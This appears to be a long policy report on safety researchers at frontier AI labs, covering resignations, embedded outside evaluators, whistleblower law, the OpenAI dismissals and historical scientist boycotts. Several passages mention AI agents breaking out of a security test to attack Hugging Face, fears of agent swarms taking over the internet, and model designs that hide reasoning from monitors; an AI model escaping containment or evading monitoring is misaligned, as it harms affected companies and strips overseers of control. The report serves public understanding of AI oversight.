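OpenAI lost several of its best-known safety staff in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the team trying to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power, even though OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured.

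Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Later that month, its board set up a safety committee that included Altman. The clearest concession after the departures was that OpenAI stopped enforcing contract terms that kept former employees from criticising it, which did not affect how it built its models. Leike continued similar research at Anthropic, so the industry did not lose his work.

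His complaint suggests that safety staff may have less influence than they hope. If the head of a team with a public promise from the company couldn't get the computers he needed, Anna's three points of influence may be too high an estimate. It may also be too low for another company or another year, because outsiders often don't hear about influence that works, such as when a safety researcher quietly postpones a launch.

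Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no example, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and gave more specific reasons in the *New York Times*. She had deep reservations about the company's advertising plans and thought ChatGPT could manipulate its users. The press treated both departures as part of a wave that also included two co-founders of xAI, who may have had different reasons. Neither resignation is known to have changed a decision, and because Sharma gave no example, it is hard to say what Anthropic could have changed in response to his.

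### Did Jacob Coxon cause the September commitments?

Coxon has the best claim to have changed something by leaving. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He left Anthropic with no shares because none vest in the first six months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. On 8 September he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

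He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach. He said in an interview that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about the corners it would have to cut as the race got tighter. He wanted rival labs to agree on a pace, and thought that stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up under their own names. Many employees had been saying the same things privately, and one at Anthropic wrote in a group chat that Coxon had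 taken the chat public.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Most of the plan depended on other companies and governments. Anthropic committed to only one step alone, which was to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

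The idea of outside evaluators was older than Coxon's resignation, although the order of events suggests that the resignation led to Altman's promise. In an essay published in June, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. METR had been assessing the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI since February, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI had also tried a small version of what Altman later promised, letting two outside researchers work in its offices from 21 July to 11 August, weeks before Coxon resigned.

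Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI, and neither involved Coxon. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July break-in at Hugging Face made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. An executive has good reason not to credit a critic who has just resigned, so Amodei's silence is weak evidence that Coxon had no influence. But Altman also said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

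The break-in also helps to explain why the resignation and the essay came so close together, since Coxon and Amodei were both reacting to it. The essay might therefore have followed even if Coxon had stayed. METR's report on the break-in, published in late August, was a "holy s—" moment for Coxon, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. Coxon wrote in his thread that incidents like this one had made agreements between American labs more feasible, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*.

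Amodei's essay links to the July staff statement, Pacing the Frontier, and uses the same phrase for the goal of his plan. More than a thousand lab employees had backed that general idea six weeks before Coxon left. But in the statement the employees asked for government help and did not ask the labs to admit evaluators, so it can't explain the specific promise.

Planned share sales might explain it better. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Some readers dismissed the essay as marketing, a view Alberto mentions but sets aside in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outside evaluators cost a company little and may reassure investors. A real slowdown would threaten the growth that makes its shares attractive, and Anthropic did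 not promise to slow down alone.

Members of Congress were also calling for investigations and regulation, partly because of the reaction to Coxon's posts. So if fear of a new law moved Amodei, Coxon deserves some of the credit.

Coxon probably brought the essay forward and made it harder for Altman to ignore, but some version of the evaluator promise was already on the way. Still, if the promise does 200 points of good spread evenly over five years, bringing it forward by even three months is worth 10 points, more than the 7 Anna would need to break even. Coxon also had less to lose than Anna. He was a capabilities researcher who had been at the company for four months, so his position was closer to Ben's, and leaving may have been the better choice even if nobody had read his posts.

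But someone deciding whether to resign can't count on getting attention. Sharma, who held a more senior post, resigned with a similar message seven months earlier and got far less response. Coxon had the advantage of speaking two weeks after METR's report, when the public had a real incident to connect with his warning. Even Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

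### What the evaluators may see and publish

The value of the September promises depends on how the labs carry them out. Outside evaluators used to have very little power. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard that work as an audit.

Anthropic announced new terms for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing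 Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

METR's staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The restriction on architecture is the most serious. Evaluators can often spot a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the summer of 2026, employees at several labs discussed efforts to develop architectures that would let models reason longer while writing less of it down. An evaluator who doesn't know the architecture may not learn that a company is adopting such a design until monitoring has become harder. Anthropic objects that this information has a high risk of leaking, and that a leak could help rivals build the same thing.

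Redactions can also hide a great deal. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That review took 11 weeks, so it must have begun before Coxon resigned, and McCandlish says it was separate from the embedded evaluators. He admits that Anthropic "redacted a lot", partly because explaining what was driving the speedup could show others how to go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi pointed out that the missing passages included some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

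OpenAI's pilot in the summer had been stricter. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. Escorts accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

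On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These gave outsiders access to unreleased models, some training data and some staff, but none of them was close to what Altman had promised. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.
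- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one it proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. They also can't read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to staff, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects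 to deepen the relationships. According to thezvi, the company presented the programme as its way of meeting the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement it had signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

The labs choose their evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them. METR takes no payment for this work, but it relies on the companies for free access to their models, as its *Featured Research* page discloses. Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to withdraw.

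Until then, evaluators need employees who stay to tell them which documents exist and which incidents deserve attention. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He then helped METR with the inquiry. The resulting report was the one that shook Coxon, so the best-known resignation of the year owed something to a researcher who had stayed. When outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in their access, Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni, who was still at OpenAI, asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain for something Altman had already promised. OpenAI dismissed both men that autumn, so neither can now raise such questions inside the company.

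## What protects staff who speak out, and what silences them?

An employee who publicly criticises an AI company risks dismissal, a lawsuit, or the loss of valuable shares. American law mainly protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

### What an employee stands to lose

Almost everyone who joins a frontier lab signs a confidentiality agreement. The companies have good reason to require one, because rivals and foreign governments would pay a great deal for the design of a leading model. But the agreement usually also covers test results, unreleased products and internal arguments. A researcher who thinks a new model will be hard to monitor may be unable to explain why without describing how it works. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but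 only to report a suspected violation of the law.

Non-disparagement agreements go further by forbidding criticism even when it reveals no secrets. Companies usually ask for them when an employee leaves, often in exchange for severance pay. If the agreement is itself secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because they have no complaints or because they agreed not to voice them.

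Shares give a company another hold over its critics. While a lab is private, staff can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company organises, so managers can punish a critic by leaving them out of a sale. The company may also be able to cancel shares. If a former researcher holds $2 million in shares and sees a 10 percent chance of losing them over one critical blog post, the expected cost of the post is $200,000. That is enough to keep most people quiet, even if the company never cancels anyone's shares. This hold weakens once staff can sell on the open market.

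Current employees can also lose their jobs. Most Americans work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason as long as its actual reason is legal. A dismissed foreign researcher on a standard work visa has about 60 days to find another employer or leave the country.

It is hard to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues cannot tell who is right, and some will presumably be more careful about objecting.

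### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that they had signed. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that April, refused and expected to lose nearly $2 million.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from their promises, unless the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

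The press coverage almost certainly caused this concession. Within days, OpenAI dropped the specific terms that Piper had described, though no law or rival had required it to. OpenAI also lost little by the change, because it gave up a power it said it had never used.

In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before speaking to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements, according to his office. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July that some of his company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. In October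 Anthropic added a similar promise to its published safety policy.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the signers were anonymous, The Hill reported, and they included every current OpenAI employee on the list. The signers argued that AI companies had little effective government oversight, so their staff were among the few people who could hold them accountable. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

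1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested pay.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for staff to take their concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
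4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met most of the first demand by releasing its former employees nearly two weeks before the letter appeared. It pointed out that it had an anonymous hotline, and later in 2024 published its policy on raising concerns. No frontier lab is known to have accepted all four principles. The fourth is the riskiest for a company, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed, and the company could not take back what they published.

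The letter probably had more effect on legislators. Its signers complained that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", and legislators later introduced several bills to correct this.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

US law might not protect an AI company employee who warns the government about a danger. Sayidali and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an OpenAI employee who realised in June 2026 that the company's agents could break out of a security test and attack another company, as they did at Hugging Face in July. The United States has no general whistleblower law. A federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as accounting fraud. Most states protect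 only reports of illegal acts, although New York's law also covers dangers to public health or safety.

Legislators can close this gap by protecting warnings about danger, or by making more dangerous conduct illegal. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, does some of both. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its framework breaks the law, and an employee can report it. But the company writes the framework, so an employee who thinks it is too weak has no violation to report.

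The main rules that could cover AI staff differ in whom they protect and where the employee has to take a concern:

| Rule | Who can use it | What they can raise | With whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and payment of legal fees |
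| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the public only in limited cases | Compensation, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| US National Labor Relations Act | Private-sector employees who act together, except supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, managers, the press and the public | Reinstatement and back pay |
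| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress and managers | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

SB 53 protects warnings about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects a safety researcher who reports such a risk, but probably not an engineer who happens to notice it. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would have had trouble qualifying for protection. Other employees in California can still use the state's general whistleblower law, but it covers only violations of law.

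Europe's rules are broader in one respect. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, so an employee who reports that a company has neglected such a risk is reporting a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Once employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. But the directive mainly helps staff who work in the EU, such as those in Dublin and Paris. Under a separate British law, DeepMind's London staff can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety even if it breaks no law.

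American labour law is the only one of these regimes that protects employees who talk to the press as readily as those who talk to an official. They don't need a union, but they must act together, and their complaint must concern their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. AI researchers who publicly called their company's model dangerous would risk the same result. They would have a stronger case if they complained that managers had forbidden them to discuss safety with one another.

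### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with two other Republicans and three Democrats on 15 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would apply the "substantial and specific danger" test to private AI companies and stop them from forcing whistleblowers' claims into private arbitration. Employees would have six years to file a claim, compared with six months under labour law, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

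The bill has support in both parties but was still pending in early November 2026. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in July the Senate voted against starting debate on the defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. Senators from both parties were blocking each other's bills that week, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its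 work* (2026).

If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That could help a bill with Democratic sponsors, though Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship.

Federal legislation could also weaken the protection that staff in California already have. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on severe AI risks, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress replaced SB 53 without adopting its whistleblower section or a better one, safety researchers in California would have only the protection they had in 2024.

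### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been trying to get rival labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

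The investigation sought the source of a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site, which claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research and was helping METR with its inquiry. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

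OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to thezvi, the company also said that the three had left a further breach of trust out of their public statements. OpenAI has not described that breach.

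The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they argue that the article hurt their own efforts to win an agreement between labs, so they had no motive to leak. Each also answers a separate charge:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, but never put in writing, that it fired him over the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules for the inquiry while he worked on it.
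- Balesni says that he removed sensitive details from his proposal before he shared it, kept his managers informed, and believed that senior colleagues supported the work. He had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.
- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem, but not what the problem was.

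The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or which written rule they broke. It also isn't known who spoke to The Information. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since describing a leaked secret would spread it further, and employers rarely discuss former staff in public. thezvi accepts this, but notes that OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and he believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

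The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed". The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but its November agreement with METR shows that it did not. None of the three is reported to have sued or filed a labour complaint.

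The dismissals could still make outside evaluation less useful. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both were giving their own accounts of their colleagues' mood, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had been right to fire all three, because employees who don't know what the offence was can't be sure of avoiding it.

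### Google's dismissals in 2024

Google's staff had a much clearer idea of why their colleagues were fired in April 2024. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, one of them in the office of the head of Google Cloud. They were protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count.

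Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting the workplace. The organisers replied that some had only been standing nearby, and dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law. Their case was difficult because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that workers who seize an employer's premises lose the protection of labour law, although workers who hold short, peaceful protests on site sometimes keep it. It was also difficult because a complaint about a customer's conduct in a war is not obviously about working conditions.

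Google kept the contract. Its staff learned from the dismissals that they would lose their jobs for holding sit-ins, which may help explain why the Google employees who opposed military work in 2026 signed letters and held no more sit-ins. The OpenAI dismissals may discourage more people, because they were over private conversations that at least two of the three dismissed employees considered part of their work.

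### Would the law protect someone who talked to an outside evaluator?

These laws would probably not protect Korbak's conversation with METR. SB 53 protects disclosures to managers, to colleagues who can investigate and to public authorities, and METR is none of these. The federal bill is also written for reports to managers and government, so it would not help. The EU directive sometimes lets employees go public, for example when officials have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but a private conversation with an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. American labour law allows appeals to outsiders, but Korbak and METR discussed the behaviour of AI agents, which has little to do with pay or hours.

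A researcher in this position would have a better chance with a claim based on what they had said inside the company. SB 53 might protect Balesni's talks with a board member and an executive if he reasonably believed that OpenAI's plans for less readable models created a specific danger of catastrophe. If he could show that his warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. Unless his contract sends such disputes to private arbitration, the company would need to describe the alleged misconduct to a judge, which might clear up much of what the public still doesn't know.

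The "Right to Warn" principles come closer to covering this case than any of the laws. The second and third would let staff take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, as long as they protected trade secrets. A legislature could achieve much the same by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. A company can also write the rule itself, as Anthropic did in October when it told its employees to share information with METR, apart from a few restricted categories. An employee who respects those limits can at least point to a written instruction, though Anthropic can change it at any time.

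## Can researchers stop a system by refusing to build it?

Researchers who can't safely voice their concerns about a system can still refuse to work on it. Scientists have refused in several ways. In a personal pledge, someone promises not to do a certain kind of work, whatever others do. In a boycott, outside scientists cut ties with an institution until it changes course. A conditional pledge binds its signers only once a stated number of others have signed.

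The signers of many open letters only ask somebody else to act. An exception is the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI. The pledge's signers, who numbered 5,218 by April 2026, promised to refuse certain work themselves. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It had 134,015 signatures. The Decoder reports that one signer was Prince Harry, who does not research superintelligence and so had no such work to refuse.

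Pacing the Frontier, the staff statement of July 2026, also called on others to act, in this case the US government. Nobody appears to have organised a sizeable public pledge in 2025 or 2026 to refuse work on superintelligence or automated AI research. The closest equivalent came from two executives, Altman and Amodei, who said they would slow down if rivals did. They named no threshold, so nobody can say when that promise would take effect.

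### The cost of refusing alone

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that paid him $1,000 a day to advise on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He wrote that his decision would not stop the programme. But he added that if everyone who knew the shield would be untrustworthy refused to take part, "there will be no program", according to Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of a magazine opposed to military research. Economists call this a collective action problem. Each person who refuses makes a personal sacrifice, but the result depends on what everyone else does, so they may all keep working even if they would rather stop together.

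Suppose a lab has 100 engineers who could build a system that automates AI research, and it needs at least 41 of them, so the project stops if 60 refuse. Each engineer who refuses loses $400,000 in pay and unvested shares, and each would willingly give up $1 million to see the project stopped.

An engineer who refuses without knowing what her colleagues will do changes the outcome only if exactly 59 others refuse. Refusing is worthwhile for her only if she thinks the chance of that is above 40 percent. If she thinks it is 2 percent, she expects a benefit of $20,000 at a cost of $400,000, so she keeps working. The other 99 do the same, although if 60 of the 100 had refused, even those 60 would each have been $600,000 better off.

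A conditional pledge removes the risk of refusing alone. For example, engineers could sign a promise to stop work on the system once 60 of them have signed, with a lawyer outside the company keeping the names secret until then. If only 30 sign, they keep working and the managers never learn their names.

Engineers may still be tempted to let others do the refusing. If 60 colleagues will sign anyway, an engineer does better by not signing, because the project stops and she keeps her $400,000. If exactly 59 others sign, adding her name leaves her $600,000 better off. She therefore gains from signing only if the chance that her signature is the 60th is more than two-thirds of the chance that 60 or more others sign. A fund that covered half of the lost pay would lower that threshold to a quarter, which is a good reason to raise money before collecting names.

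Signers may also break their word. No court is likely to enforce the pledge, and managers would offer bonuses to anyone who stayed. If 15 percent of the 60 give in, 51 people refuse, the project continues with the other 49, and the refusers together lose $20.4 million without stopping it. The organisers therefore need to set the threshold at 71, so that 60 still refuse. The threshold must be higher still if the lab can recruit replacements or use AI tools to manage with fewer people.

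| Situation | Engineers the project needs | Must refuse | Must sign, if 15% break their word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 41 | 60 | 71 |
| Lab hires 10 replacements | 41 | 70 | 83 |
| Lab hires 10, and AI tools halve the work | 21 | 90 | 106 |

The last threshold is impossible to reach because the lab has only 100 such engineers. The refusers could still delay the project while their replacements learned the job, so a pledge to stop for three months is more likely to work than a permanent one.

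### A pause among biologists

The best-known scientific refusal was a pause of this sort. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

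No scientist is known to have broken the pause. The letter had no formal threshold, but its signers included the inventors of the technique, so other biologists could see that their strongest competitors were waiting too. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them relied on public grants that officials could withhold. The letter also proposed the conference, so it asked nobody to give up the research for good. Little money was at stake yet, since Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976.

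### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times (2018) reported that the two would develop AI for weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", and that 25 KAIST researchers would take part.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, organised a boycott of the South Korean institute KAIST by more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints their letter of 4 April. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president gave assurances that KAIST's centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The president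 gave those assurances within days, and the researchers called off the boycott on 9 April.

None of these researchers worked at the centre, so they had no labour to withhold. Instead, they threatened KAIST's standing among foreign scientists, while giving up almost nothing themselves. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist in the United States, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018). But the threat was powerful because it covered the whole university. A boycott would have hurt hundreds of KAIST scientists who had nothing to do with weapons and could complain to the president.

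KAIST conceded very little. The president said the university had never intended to build such weapons, and the boycotters had asked only for a statement. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the centre stayed open and that its tasks included a command system, object tracking and navigation for an unmanned submarine. Walsh said at first that the president's letter had left some of his questions unanswered.

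In 2023 KAIST began developing very small military drones with the defence ministry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones*. That doesn't break KAIST's promise if people control what the drones attack. But the boycotters had arranged no inspections, so they had no way to check whether KAIST was keeping it.

### What became of the autonomous weapons pledge

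Three months after the boycott ended, many of the same researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" any effort to develop, make, sell or use such weapons. Earlier letters from some of the signers had only asked the United Nations for rules, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). The pledge launched with the support of 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, while Elon Musk and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed as individuals.

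The best-known signers have since moved towards military work. When Google dropped its own weapons pledge in February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the blog post justifying the change, citing a "global competition" for AI leadership, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI entered a Pentagon contest to produce voice-controlled drone swarms, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported. Later phases include finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder.

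It is hard to say whether either man has broken his word. Google's new principles permit weapons work but do not require it. The pledge might not cover a drone swarm if a person approves every strike, but might cover it if the person only says "clear that hill". It doesn't specify how much human control is enough or who decides. No one seems to have checked systematically what the other organisations have done since 2018.

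Signing also required little sacrifice, since in 2018 neither DeepMind nor Musk's companies had an autonomous weapons business to give up. Keeping the pledge meant forgoing significant revenue only once the Pentagon was offering large AI contracts. By then, a signer who ignored it could expect a few hostile columns but no other penalty.

### The scientists who refused Star Wars money

American physicists made a larger and more precise promise in the 1980s. The office in charge of Reagan's missile shield, which critics called Star Wars, gave research grants to universities because it wanted the professors' reputations as well as their work. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that the office openly said it was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that a grant to someone at MIT would help. MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected that his university "will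 not be so used", as Physics Today reported.

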